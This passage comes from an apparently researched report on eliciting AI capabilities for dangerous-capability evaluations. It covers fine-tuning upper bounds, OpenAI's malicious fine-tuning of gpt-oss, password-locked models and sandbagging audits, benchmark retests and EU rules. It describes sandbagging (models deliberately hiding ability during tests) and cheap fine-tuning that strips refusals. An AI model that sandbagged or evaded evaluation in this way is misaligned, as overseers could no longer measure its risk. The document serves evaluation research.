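|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 10 | 22 |
| Repairs only | 0 of 10 | 27 |
| Repairs and hints | 1 of 10 | 32 |
| Repairs, hints and supplied steps | 4 of 10 | 32 |

Each row includes the runs above it, continued with more help. From these invented figures, an evaluator could report that the agent finished none of its ten runs without hints. It would be wrong to claim that the model is safe in the hands of a skilled group, because such a group could supply all the help in the last row. The single success with hints also needs a closer look, because if a novice could have given the hint, the negative result doesn't hold for novices either.

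## Fine-tuning a model on the task as an upper bound

Besides giving an agent hints and repairs during a run, an evaluator can fine-tune the model beforehand, training it further on the kind of operation the test contains. If the model still fails after experts have fine-tuned it for the operation, someone who only prompts the original model is unlikely to succeed. The fine-tuned model's score would then be an upper bound on what attackers could achieve with the model, whereas a score obtained by prompting is only a lower bound.

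This argument holds only if the test was sound and the evaluator trained the model at least as well as any attacker in the threat model could. Training can teach a model to work within a short timeout or an awkward command format, but it cannot supply a program that the simulated network lacks. In the earlier example, with even starting odds and a 30% risk of a blocking fault, the evaluator still saw a 24% chance that the model was able after ten failures. If training taught the model to overcome two thirds of those faults, the risk would fall to 10%, and the same ten failures would leave an 11% chance.

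### Two ways to train a model

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer collects demonstrations of the task done well and adjusts the model's weights to make similar responses more likely. This requires a person or another model that can already do the task.

Reinforcement learning requires only a way to score attempts. The model tries the task many times, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The method can only strengthen behaviour the model already shows occasionally, because if every attempt fails, all the scores are the same and the model learns nothing.

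### Why long runs are hard to train on

Take the earlier operation with four equally hard stages.

| | One stage | All four stages |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 30% | 0.8% |
| Chance that 16 attempts include a success | 99.7% | 12% |
| Average number of attempts to collect 64 successes | 213 | 7,900 |

A trainer who rewards only complete success would see most batches of 16 attempts fail entirely and teach the model nothing.

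Long attempts also make this training expensive and slow. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) used a form of reinforcement learning in which the model wrote 640 answers per round and trained on the best 64, for 50 rounds. Those 32,000 attempts are affordable when each is a short answer. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of $80 for an attempt at The Last Ones, and at that price 32,000 attempts would cost about $2.6 million. Each round also has to wait for the previous round's model. If one attempt took ten hours, 50 rounds would take about three weeks even with unlimited computers.

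A single score at the end of a long run also gives little information about which of the run's thousands of actions mattered. The training reinforces useless steps in a successful run along with the useful ones, and it takes many more runs to tell them apart.

Finally, there are few long simulations to train on. The trainer needs many different ones so that the model learns the skill instead of one network's layout. Some also have to be held out for the test. When OpenAI fine-tuned a model for cyber operations in 2025, it had 264 CTF challenges to train on but only five simulated networks, and needed all five for testing.

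### Training on components or on the whole chain

Component tasks avoid most of these problems because they are short and plentiful, and the model can often complete them. A small improvement on them could also greatly increase success on the full chain. If training raised the success rate per step from 95% to 98%, and the improvement carried over fully, success on a 32-step chain would rise from 19% to 52%.

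Improvement from fine-tuning on short tasks may not carry over to the long test. A short task gives the model no practice at keeping notes for later, resuming work after context compaction or abandoning an approach that has used millions of tokens. If long runs fail for these reasons, a model could become excellent at the component tasks and still be unable to finish the full test.

Some training methods are compromises between the two. Rewarding milestones makes rewards more frequent, but may teach the model to collect milestones that don't help it complete the task. Starting attempts from checkpoints shortens them, but the model practises from cleaner states than it would reach alone. Training on long harmless tasks can teach memory and persistence, but not the skills of the harmful domain.

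The evaluator should therefore say what the training covered. If a model trained only on the components still fails the full chain, that training was not enough, but the model might succeed after training on whole chains.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI carried out the best-documented study of this kind before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe fine-tuning the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

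They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect data in the harmful domain, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. The budget is generous, given that OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed $2 an hour.

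Wallace and colleagues trained the model mainly with reinforcement learning, using the same software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. One stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to almost zero. They then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser, and another on the 264 CTFs with a command line and a browser.

In biology, they compared the result with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that does not refuse, and with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. In cybersecurity, they compared it only with o3.

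| Test | Result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Written questions about biological threats | Above the approximate expert baseline; the released model scored zero because it refused |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical biological knowledge | One point above o3 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Below o3 and below the expert baseline |
| Four biology tests run with SecureBio, an outside non-profit | Similar to o3 on average; about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
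| Professional-level CTFs | 3 points below o3; no clear gain over the original model |
| Five simulated networks | 0% without hints, as for every other model tested |

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the company's "High" level in either field. In biology, that level means meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI also concluded that the release would add little to what attackers could already do with open models, because at least one of those models scored close to gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned the rival open models, so the comparison probably understates what those models could do and overstates the relative danger of gpt-oss. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

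The biology results are informative because the training clearly worked. Scores rose substantially on many tests, mostly because the model stopped refusing and could use the browser. Taking the most common answer from more attempts at each multiple-choice question did not raise scores further.

The cyber results give a much weaker upper bound. The original model never refused the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser also made little difference, since in 74% of attempts the trained model did not try to use it, and in only 4% did it find something useful. Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successes and a scaffold in which the model chose the best of several proposed actions. Neither added more than four percentage points.

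Most of the failures Wallace and colleagues saw had little to do with cybersecurity. The agent misjudged tool timeouts, wasted time on slow commands, called tools incorrectly, and gave up too soon and guessed. METR's guidelines would class some of these failures as spurious. OpenAI had trained the model to bring out its worst-case capabilities but still tested it in a simple scaffold, where ordinary agent failures kept it from finishing. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this limit and cite Singer and colleagues' work on higher-level tools.

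None of the 264 training tasks was a long operation, so the zero scores on the networks also do not show how the model would have done after practice on similar ones. OpenAI ran 30 trials for each evaluation. If a model failed all 30 on one network, its true success rate there could still be as high as 10% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker with 12 attempts would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once.

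OpenAI's two documents conflict on whether hints helped. Wallace and colleagues write that every model scored 0% unless it had hints, which implies that hints produced some successes. According to the model card, no model solved any network even with hints. If Wallace and colleagues are right, some models could carry out an operation when given a rough plan, which a skilled attacker could supply.

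For the professional CTFs, Wallace and colleagues also estimated what persistence could achieve. They used the formula

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the chance of success on one attempt. If α is 1, this is the usual formula for independent attempts. A smaller α means that repeated attempts tend to fail in the same way, so each new one adds less. From the fitted curve, they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them. They thought this might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker working on a private copy, but would probably deter one who has to stay hidden on a live system.

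### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. For example, it added training data on protocol errors and a new test of protocol debugging. It declined to apply a stronger scaffold to every evaluation because it expected little gain.

METR (2025) published its own account of the review. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and considered five of the urgent ones implemented and the sixth partly addressed. The review was narrow because OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement and removed one passage at OpenAI's request, though it says its conclusions did not change.

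METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for its "High" level. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. This weakens the argument for outside readers, because they can see roughly how capable the trained model was but not what level of capability OpenAI would have called dangerous.

Comparing the model with o3 only partly fills this gap. METR describes o3 as close to the threshold because it had beaten expert baselines on three of four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. Much of the case that o3 and the fine-tuned model were below "High" therefore seemed to depend on this one benchmark, and OpenAI had to rerun all its models on a corrected version because the earlier one overestimated performance.

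METR was also not asked about attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. It gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights. The start-up might mean no harm, but anyone could then use them.

### Experiments with hidden abilities of known size

Nobody knows the true ability of a model like gpt-oss, so it is hard to tell whether training brought out all of it. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this problem by hiding an ability on purpose. They trained a "password-locked" model, which performs well when the prompt contains a secret password and otherwise imitates a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the ability by fine-tuning without the password, and compared the result with the model's score when given the password.

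| Training method | How much of the hidden ability it recovered |
|---|---|
| Good demonstrations, for programming and mathematics | Nearly all, often from a single example |
| Good demonstrations, for multiple-choice questions | Most, after a few hundred examples |
| Good demonstrations, for explaining errors in code | A large part, but never all |
| Demonstrations from a weaker model | Often much less than the full ability |
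| Reinforcement learning, for programming and explaining errors | Most, if the locked model already gave some good answers |
| Reinforcement learning, for mathematics | Little when the locked model hardly ever succeeded |

Training on demonstrations in one area of mathematics often restored the model's ability in other locked areas too, in some cases even when each area had its own password. But training in an area that the researchers had never locked did little to restore the locked abilities.

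*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a harder test with larger models. Sandbagging means deliberately hiding ability during a test, which a future model might do without being trained to. One team locked two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, so that they imitated a much smaller model. Another team tried to distinguish these copies from three models with no hidden abilities.

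Prompting was unreliable because one of the locked models gained less from special prompts than some models with nothing hidden, and unrelated prompts sometimes raised scores too. But fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of each task recovered all of the hidden ability in both locked models, while training them only to stop refusing recovered none.

One of the two locked models had its ability hidden across many tasks, and training on a demonstration of one task usually unlocked others too. The other model's ability was hidden only on CTFs, so training on other tasks helped little. Training on the components of a long task could also help little if long chains are the only place an ability fails to appear.

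Hofstätter and colleagues also used password-locked models to study elicitation, in *The Elicitation Game* (2025).

### Why these results may not carry over to long runs

Greenblatt et al. and Taylor et al. both found that a single demonstration can be very effective. But their tasks were short, and the longest were CTF challenges of the kind AI agents have attempted for years. A demonstration of a complete attack simulation could run to tens of millions of tokens, far more than fits in one context window, so the trainer would have to split it up and might lose the connections between early and late steps.

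The experiments also used stronger models to provide the demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues used GPT-4 to teach much smaller models, and Taylor and colleagues used a stronger Claude model. The most capable model in existence has no stronger model to copy. Human experts can demonstrate a 20-hour operation, but slowly and at great expense. If the trainer uses a weaker model's demonstrations instead, the measured performance may fall well short of the model's true ability. Greenblatt and colleagues make this criticism of Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

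Reinforcement learning would need no teacher, but it failed when the model almost never succeeded at the start of training, as happens with a long end-to-end test.

Password-locked abilities may also be unusually easy to recover, because the researchers taught each model the task before or while hiding the ability, so the model already had the skill. In a small experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples as models locked later. An ability that a model has never been trained on as a whole, such as combining many separate skills over a day's work, could take far more examples.

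These experiments are still the best available way to check a training method, because they act as a positive control. Before relying on a failed attempt at fine-tuning, an evaluator could hide a model's known ability to do a long harmless task and see whether the same method recovers it. If it doesn't, the method's failure on a harmful task of the same length is only weak evidence that the model can't do that task.

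### Revealing an ability and adding one

Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish the abilities a model shows from those it possesses. A model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out. A prompt that supplies the ability doesn't count. For example, if a model translated French with a whole French dictionary in its prompt, that wouldn't prove it could already translate French.

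Fine-tuning can reveal an ability that a model already has, but it can also add a new one, and the final score doesn't show which happened. In Taylor and colleagues' test of the locked model that hid its ability on CTFs, the password raised the score by 13 percentage points, while training on one demonstration raised it by about 35. At least 22 points of that gain came from something other than the ability the researchers had hidden. The model might have learned something new, or the original Llama model might have had further ability that nobody had brought out. Part of the gain may also be luck, because the method kept whichever stage of training scored highest on the test itself.

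The models with nothing hidden sometimes improved too. One gained 10 points on hard science questions after a single demonstration. On tic-tac-toe, training brought most models to nearly 100%, but the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen.

Several signs can help an evaluator judge which of the two has happened.

| Observation | If training revealed the ability | If training added it |
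|---|---|---|
| Amount of training needed | A few examples | Many examples or a long training run |
| Success on new tasks that need the same skill | Rises as well | May stay low, especially if the model memorised answers |
| The same training on a model known to lack the skill | Helps little | Helps in the same way |
| Best prompts and scaffold on the untrained model | Sometimes succeed | Never succeed |

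None of these signs is conclusive, because a strong model may learn a new skill from few examples, and a model may need many examples before it shows a skill it already had. The comparison with a model that lacks the skill is probably the most useful, because it measures how much of the skill a model can learn from the training alone.

### When the "upper bound" is too low or too high

Training that is too weak leaves the measured score below what an attacker could reach. OpenAI's cyber training may have been too weak because it included no long operations. The evaluator can check for this by plotting the score against the amount of training, just as one would plot it against a token budget. If the score was still rising when training stopped, an attacker who trained for longer could do better.

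Training can also make a model worse at skills the training did not cover. Taylor and colleagues taught two harmless models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages. Both lost about ten percentage points on CTFs, although the training had nothing to do with security. A trained model might get better at finding weaknesses but worse at keeping notes, and so fail more end-to-end runs. Wei and colleagues found a milder form of this problem when their agent trained on its own successes and began to repeat itself more. An evaluator should test the original model alongside the trained one and count a success by either.

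Fine-tuning can make the score too high. An agent trained on the simulated network it is later tested on could memorise the route to the database without getting better at attacking other networks. The remedy, as with a scaffold tailored to one simulation, is to test the agent on a second network. OpenAI took a similar precaution when it blocked websites containing solutions to its CTFs.

Finally, if training adds an ability that some users could not add themselves, the score will overstate what the model can do for them. It is still a valid upper bound, but a loose one. A failure by the trained model would reassure the evaluator, but a success would not show that an untrained model is dangerous when those users have it.

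Weak training and damaged skills are the serious problems for a negative result, because either can make a capable model look safe. Failure after training on the test itself is stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability, provided the training did not damage its other skills.

### Which attackers the method fits

How much a fine-tuned result means depends on whether the attacker could do similar training.

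| Who uses the model | What a failure after fine-tuning shows | What a success after fine-tuning shows |
|---|---|---|
| A person with an ordinary account | Prompting alone is unlikely to be enough | Little, because this person cannot train the model |
| A customer who can fine-tune a hosted model | Good evidence if the evaluator trained the model more than the provider allows | A real risk if the provider would allow similar training |
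| Someone with published or stolen weights and a moderate budget | Good evidence if the evaluator used similar resources and a good scaffold | A direct estimate of the danger |
| A leading laboratory or a state | Weak evidence, because this attacker may train the model better | At least this much is possible |

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes judging open models by what a well-resourced actor could get from them through fine-tuning, and closed models by how the provider deploys them. The standard for closed models makes sense for ordinary customers but doesn't account for theft of the weights. A developer that takes theft seriously has to test a closed model the same way as an open one.

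*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 demonstration in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service, compromised a model's safety training. Almost anyone can therefore remove a hosted model's refusals if the provider offers fine-tuning without effective checks. Adding a difficult skill takes far more data, expertise and computing, so an evaluator should report the two kinds of training separately. Testing a version with only its refusals removed better shows what a novice could get from the model, while testing one fully trained in the harmful domain better shows what a skilled group could get.

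The bound also becomes less reliable over time, because an attacker who downloads a model can combine it years later with better scaffolds, new training methods and demonstrations from stronger models. If the fine-tuned model only just falls short at release, there is little margin for these improvements. The *Framework* suggests treating an open model as having crossed a danger threshold at a lower measured ability than a closed one. A similar margin is also sensible when the developer could fine-tune the model only on components of the task.

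## Published low results that were tested again

Any margin for future improvement is partly a guess, but past retests give some idea of how much a low score can change. Evaluators have sometimes published a low or negative result, and then they or others tested again. What a higher score means depends on what changed between the two tests.

| What changed | What a higher score shows |
|---|---|
| Only the effort: the same model gets a better scaffold, a larger budget or more attempts | Direct evidence that the earlier test underelicited the model |
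| The scoring or the task: the evaluator corrects a fault | The earlier figure was wrong, although the agent may have worked equally well both times |
| The model: the evaluator tests a newer model or a later version of the same one | Progress in AI, and no evidence that anyone underestimated the earlier model |

### Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data of a published scientific paper and asks it to reproduce particular results. In late 2025 the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares many models by running them in the same scaffolds, reported a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5. Within about a week, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the leaderboard's team that the same model did far better in Claude Code. Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, reports that the team spent three days checking Carlini's claim and confirmed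 a score of 78%.

The team also found faults in nine tasks. In eight, the grading software had rejected answers that people judged correct, for example because of tiny rounding differences or because the question was ambiguous. The ninth was impossible because a dataset was no longer online. After these corrections, the score was 95%.

The new scaffold therefore added 36 percentage points and the corrections another 17. Only the 36 points are evidence of underelicitation. That figure is approximate because the team regraded the answers from Claude Code, and some answers from the original scaffold, CORE-Agent, may also have been correct but marked wrong.

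The run that scored 42% cost $169 and the run that scored 78% cost $87, according to the leaderboard's pages *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and *Claude Code*, so higher spending does not explain the gain. The same change of scaffold affected other Claude models differently.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code, before regrading |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
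| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent, and this could have warned the team that something was wrong. Kapoor was unsure of the cause. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

The grading errors had gone unnoticed partly because scores were low. When the team built the benchmark, the best agent scored around 20%. Stronger agents later found correct methods that the designers had not expected, and the software marked them wrong. If no agent has completed a simulation, the scoring of its final objective has never been tested on a successful agent run, so a fault there could remain hidden while the result stays negative.

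### Scoring faults in METR's tasks

METR measures time horizons largely with HCAST, a collection of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some of the tasks had confusing instructions, loopholes that agents could exploit, or errors in the scoring software. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR updated 53 tasks, removed 15, added 73 and measured 14 models again. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%. METR changed the scoring, the instructions and the mix of tasks together, so these figures don't show how much the scoring errors alone had lowered any model's horizon.

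The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 show how hard it is to detect the effect of a small correction. METR's comparison gives the model's horizon only on the old tasks, where it was 122 minutes in METR's old evaluation software and 164 minutes in the new software, a rise of 34%. But the confidence intervals were 56 to 247 minutes and 71 to 437 minutes, so chance could easily explain the rise. METR reported a significant difference between the old and new software for only two of the five models it compared, GPT-4o and o3, and both did better in the old software.

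In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction. With an error that large, fixing the scoring of a few tasks would rarely change a conclusion about what a model can do. A scoring fault matters much more in a long simulation with one final objective, because it can cause every success to be scored as a failure.

Corrections can also lower a score. In March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in how it fitted its curves. The agents' runs stayed the same, but the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

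### Hacking challenges for high-school students

An older case from cybersecurity combines all three kinds of change. InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 CTF challenges at high-school level. In March 2024, Phuong and colleagues reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of the 81 they used, or about 29%. That December, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported 95% in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*. They used only well-known methods.

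Turtayev and colleagues tested OpenAI's models on a slightly different set of challenges, so the rise from 29% to 95% does not measure underelicitation of Gemini 1.0. But they also varied the setup while keeping GPT-4o as the model that chose the actions, which gives a fairer comparison.

| Setup | Challenges solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|
| Original scaffold, one attempt | 26 |
| Original scaffold, ten attempts | 43 |
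| Improved ReAct scaffold, five attempts | 78 |
| The same, with a plan written by GPT-4o | 79 |
| The same, with a plan written by the stronger model o1-preview | 81 |

With GPT-4o alone, the improved scaffold solved 36 more challenges in five attempts than the original had solved in ten. This is direct evidence of underelicitation. The original scaffold allowed ten turns, showed the agent only its last five actions and cut each output to 500 characters. Turtayev and colleagues gave the agent its full history, more turns, a reliable format for commands and the programs it had tried to use. When they removed one improvement at a time from the final setup, going back to the old command format caused the largest loss, eight challenges.

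Correcting the task set also raised GPT-4's score. Turtayev and colleagues excluded 15 challenges, most of which depended on websites that no longer worked. GPT-4 had solved 40 of the original 100 (40%) in an earlier study by other researchers, and it solved 40 of the remaining 85 (47%) in a single attempt at each.

The 95% score probably somewhat overstates general hacking skill. Turtayev and colleagues improved the agent on the same challenges they used to report its score, and some of the answers may have been in the model's training data. When they asked an agent to submit flags without solving the challenges, it got nine right, although seven of those seemed easy enough to solve almost immediately. GPT-4o would have had any memorised answers in the original scaffold too, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

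Both this case and CORE-Bench involve short tasks. The improved agent often solved a challenge in one or two turns, and CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code ran in less than 45 minutes. These results show that a competent evaluator can miss half of a model's ability, but they don't show how much a better setup would add over 20 hours of work. The gain could be larger on a long run, because small faults accumulate, or smaller if the model cannot combine its skills. The closest case on harder cyber tasks is GPT-5.5's single success on ExploitBench after a change of scaffold.

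### The Last Ones through 2026

AISI's reports on The Last Ones, a long simulation, contain a series of results with budgets of up to 100 million tokens per run. AISI has seen no model finish it with a budget below 30 million.

| Report | Model | Runs that finished |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| First report on GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
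| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |

Mythos Preview rose from three completions to six after AISI received a newer checkpoint (here, a saved version of the model's weights) between its two reports. The two results therefore describe different models with the same product name, so the rise is not evidence of better elicitation. AISI used the results to show that later versions of a model can be noticeably more capable.

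Chance could also explain the difference. If both versions had the same success rate, the newer one would still do at least this much better about 18% of the time. Cooling Tower, the industrial simulation, is better evidence of progress, because the earlier version failed to complete it and the newer version completed it in three of ten attempts. This result does not show whether the earlier version could also have completed it with more effort.

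The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 completed two runs in ten. AISI's May report gives three in ten under the same model name and doesn't explain the difference. A model with a true success rate of 25% would finish exactly two of ten runs 28% of the time and exactly three 25% of the time, so the extra completion is no evidence of better elicitation.

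To measure an elicitation gain on The Last Ones, AISI would have to run the same version of a model in an old and a new setup, with enough attempts in each to rule out luck. These reports contain no such comparison, but they do contain negative results worth retesting. AISI gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ten runs each, with at most 10 million tokens per run. Neither model could realistically have finished on that budget, although older models usually gained little from larger budgets.

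The results on Zero Energy also come from different models. The two Astra models' successes show progress since GPT-5.6 Sol, and nobody has reported a second test of Sol with more effort. Mathur reports that a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, so a corrected version might be harder for the Astra models. If Sol also had this extra access, its failure is slightly stronger evidence, because the test was easier than AISI had planned.

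### A negative result that held up

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could answer the central questions of two unpublished research papers. One concerned the personalities that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when a model's data no longer resemble its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus separate computing for experiments. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agent's two papers and gave one a 2 and the other a 1, on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

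The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but abandoned promising ideas after small tests. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats instead of changing their approach.

Kirgis and colleagues had already tried to improve the same model's performance. In pilot runs without the model's reasoning mode, the literature reviews and writing were worse, so they switched to a very high reasoning setting. They also asked another model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the scaffold, and they extended the deadline by 24 hours. The papers got better, but the main failures remained. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so a larger budget alone would probably not have helped.

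They then gave the question about changing data to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software, with the same limits on time and money. If the agent stopped early, the scaffold had another copy of the model review the paper and then resumed the run. Sol found a more realistic dataset than Opus had, but its experiments were again too small and it made no original contribution.

This was a useful but partial retest. It changed the model and the scaffold together, so it shows little about whether Opus 4.8 could have done better in another scaffold. It covered one of the two questions with a single run, and the researchers spent less time refining the new scaffold. Sol also used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains why Sol's experiments were small, so a larger budget might have helped Sol, though it probably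 would not have helped Opus.

Three failed papers are also a small sample. If agents of this generation could write an acceptable paper in 30% of runs, three independent attempts would all fail about a third of the time. Stronger evidence for a real limit comes from the transcripts, which show similar poor decisions in different setups, and from signs that the tools worked. An agent using a similar setup had earlier built and submitted the iPhone app, and that success serves as a rough positive control. However, a software bug reset the Opus agents' sessions 14 times in one run and five times in the other. The researchers doubt that this mattered, because both papers were poor, but two runs on different questions cannot show whether it did.

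The researchers' expectations are also relevant. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. Before they had results, they asked twelve collaborators for predictions, and two thirds said the scaffold's limits might explain a failed run. The team released reviews and logs so that others could check its interpretation, but withheld the detailed logs for the paper that was still unpublished.

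The negative result therefore held up under a modest challenge. If a newer model later answers the same questions well, that will show that models have improved, but not what Opus 4.8 could have done.

### Which retests get published

These cases were not chosen at random, so they can't show how often published low results are wrong. A retest that doubles a model's score is a striking finding, so it may be more likely to be written up than one that repeats the low score.

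Suppose evaluators retest 100 low results and overturn 20 of them. If they publish 90% of the overturned results and 15% of the confirmed ones, readers will see 18 reversals and 12 confirmations. It will look as if 60% of low results were wrong, when the true share was 20%.

The choice of what to retest adds to the problem, because people are more likely to retest results that seem odd, such as Opus 4.5 scoring below its predecessor, and those results are more likely to be wrong. Results that nobody questions may never be retested. When METR revised its tasks, it retested only 14 of 33 earlier models, partly because it left out models that had been far behind the best ones at release.

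METR's comparison of its two evaluation systems is a rare example of a routine retest. On the revised tasks, GPT-4o's time horizon went from 6 minutes in the old system to 5 in the new one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 56 to 57, and o3's from 116 to 119. METR put these results in an appendix, whereas the CORE-Bench reversal was published with an announcement that the benchmark was solved.

Selection can also hide errors that evaluators catch before publication. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR often has to restart runs because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. If a repair raises the score, readers see only the final figure. A low result that has been through such checks deserves more trust than a first attempt, so the reversal rate among hurried tests would overstate the risk of reversal for careful ones. Evaluators may also publish a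 low score while declining to treat it as a negative result, as METR did with o1-preview, which leaves a later test nothing to overturn.

Evaluators could estimate how often negative results are wrong by retesting a random sample of them with more effort, using the same model versions, and committing in advance to publish every outcome. They would have to do this while the models were still available. METR could not remeasure some models it had tested earlier because their developers had withdrawn them.

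## What rules require and what developers disclose

Few readers of a negative result can repeat the test, so they rely on the effort that rules require of the developer and on what the developer reports about that effort. The most detailed rules are in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models.

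### The EU Code of Practice

Signing the Code is voluntary, and developers may comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways. The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Developers that sign must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. Their methods must match what people who might misuse the model could achieve in each risk scenario the developer has described. They must also match the scaffolds and tools of the products in which the model will run, including products the developer is only considering. Other duties address most of the incidental causes of failure.

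| Possible cause of a false negative | Duty under the Code |
|---|---|
| Small budget or too few attempts | Provide enough computing for sufficiently long runs, parallel runs and reruns |
| Bugs and refusals | Provide engineers to find and fix those that might lower the measured ability |
| Safeguards that block the agent | Give evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards |
| Rushed work | Allow enough time; at least 20 business days suits most risks and methods |
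| Abilities that the test missed or that appear later | Add a safety margin |

The Code's appendix on evaluations specifies no token count, number of attempts or way to tell whether a run was long enough. AISI's minimum informative budget could provide the last of these once AISI has defined it. The appendix also requires "internal validity" but doesn't mention positive controls, which would help to establish it.

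The duty to test with the means misusers would have is only as strict as the scenarios the developer writes. If a scenario describes a novice with an ordinary account, a standard agent with a modest budget may be enough. If it describes someone who has stolen the weights, the evaluator has to fine-tune the model too. Another part of the Code helps check this choice by requiring developers to state which attackers their security measures are meant to stop. A developer that lists weight thieves among those attackers but tests only with prompts would need to explain the difference.

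A model does not need outside evaluation if it is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one that has already passed. To qualify, the new model must introduce no materially different risk scenario, score no higher on lightweight benchmarks, and have no known differences that would materially raise the risk. The developer may disregard minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.

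This is a weak point for long operations. As the earlier arithmetic showed, a small gain in accuracy per step can double the length of chain an agent completes, and a lightweight benchmark would hardly register that gain. The Code does tell developers to allow a wide margin for measurement error when they make the comparison.

Before release, the developer sends a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models. The report has to explain how evaluators elicited the model's abilities, what resources they had, what margin the developer applied, and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate the safety argument. It also has to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more.

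For an end-to-end test, these samples could be transcripts of whole runs. If a fault ruined every run, all five samples would contain it, though a reader would still have to spot it. If it ruined one run in ten, five samples from a large set would include at least one affected run only 41% of the time.

### OpenAI's frameworks

Developers also write their own rules. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet the EU Code and a Californian law. In it, the company says it treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. It adds safety margins when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and it has treated models as crossing a danger threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

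End-to-end runs are directly relevant to the thresholds. OpenAI's second tier of cyber risk includes models that automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. Its third tier includes models that devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

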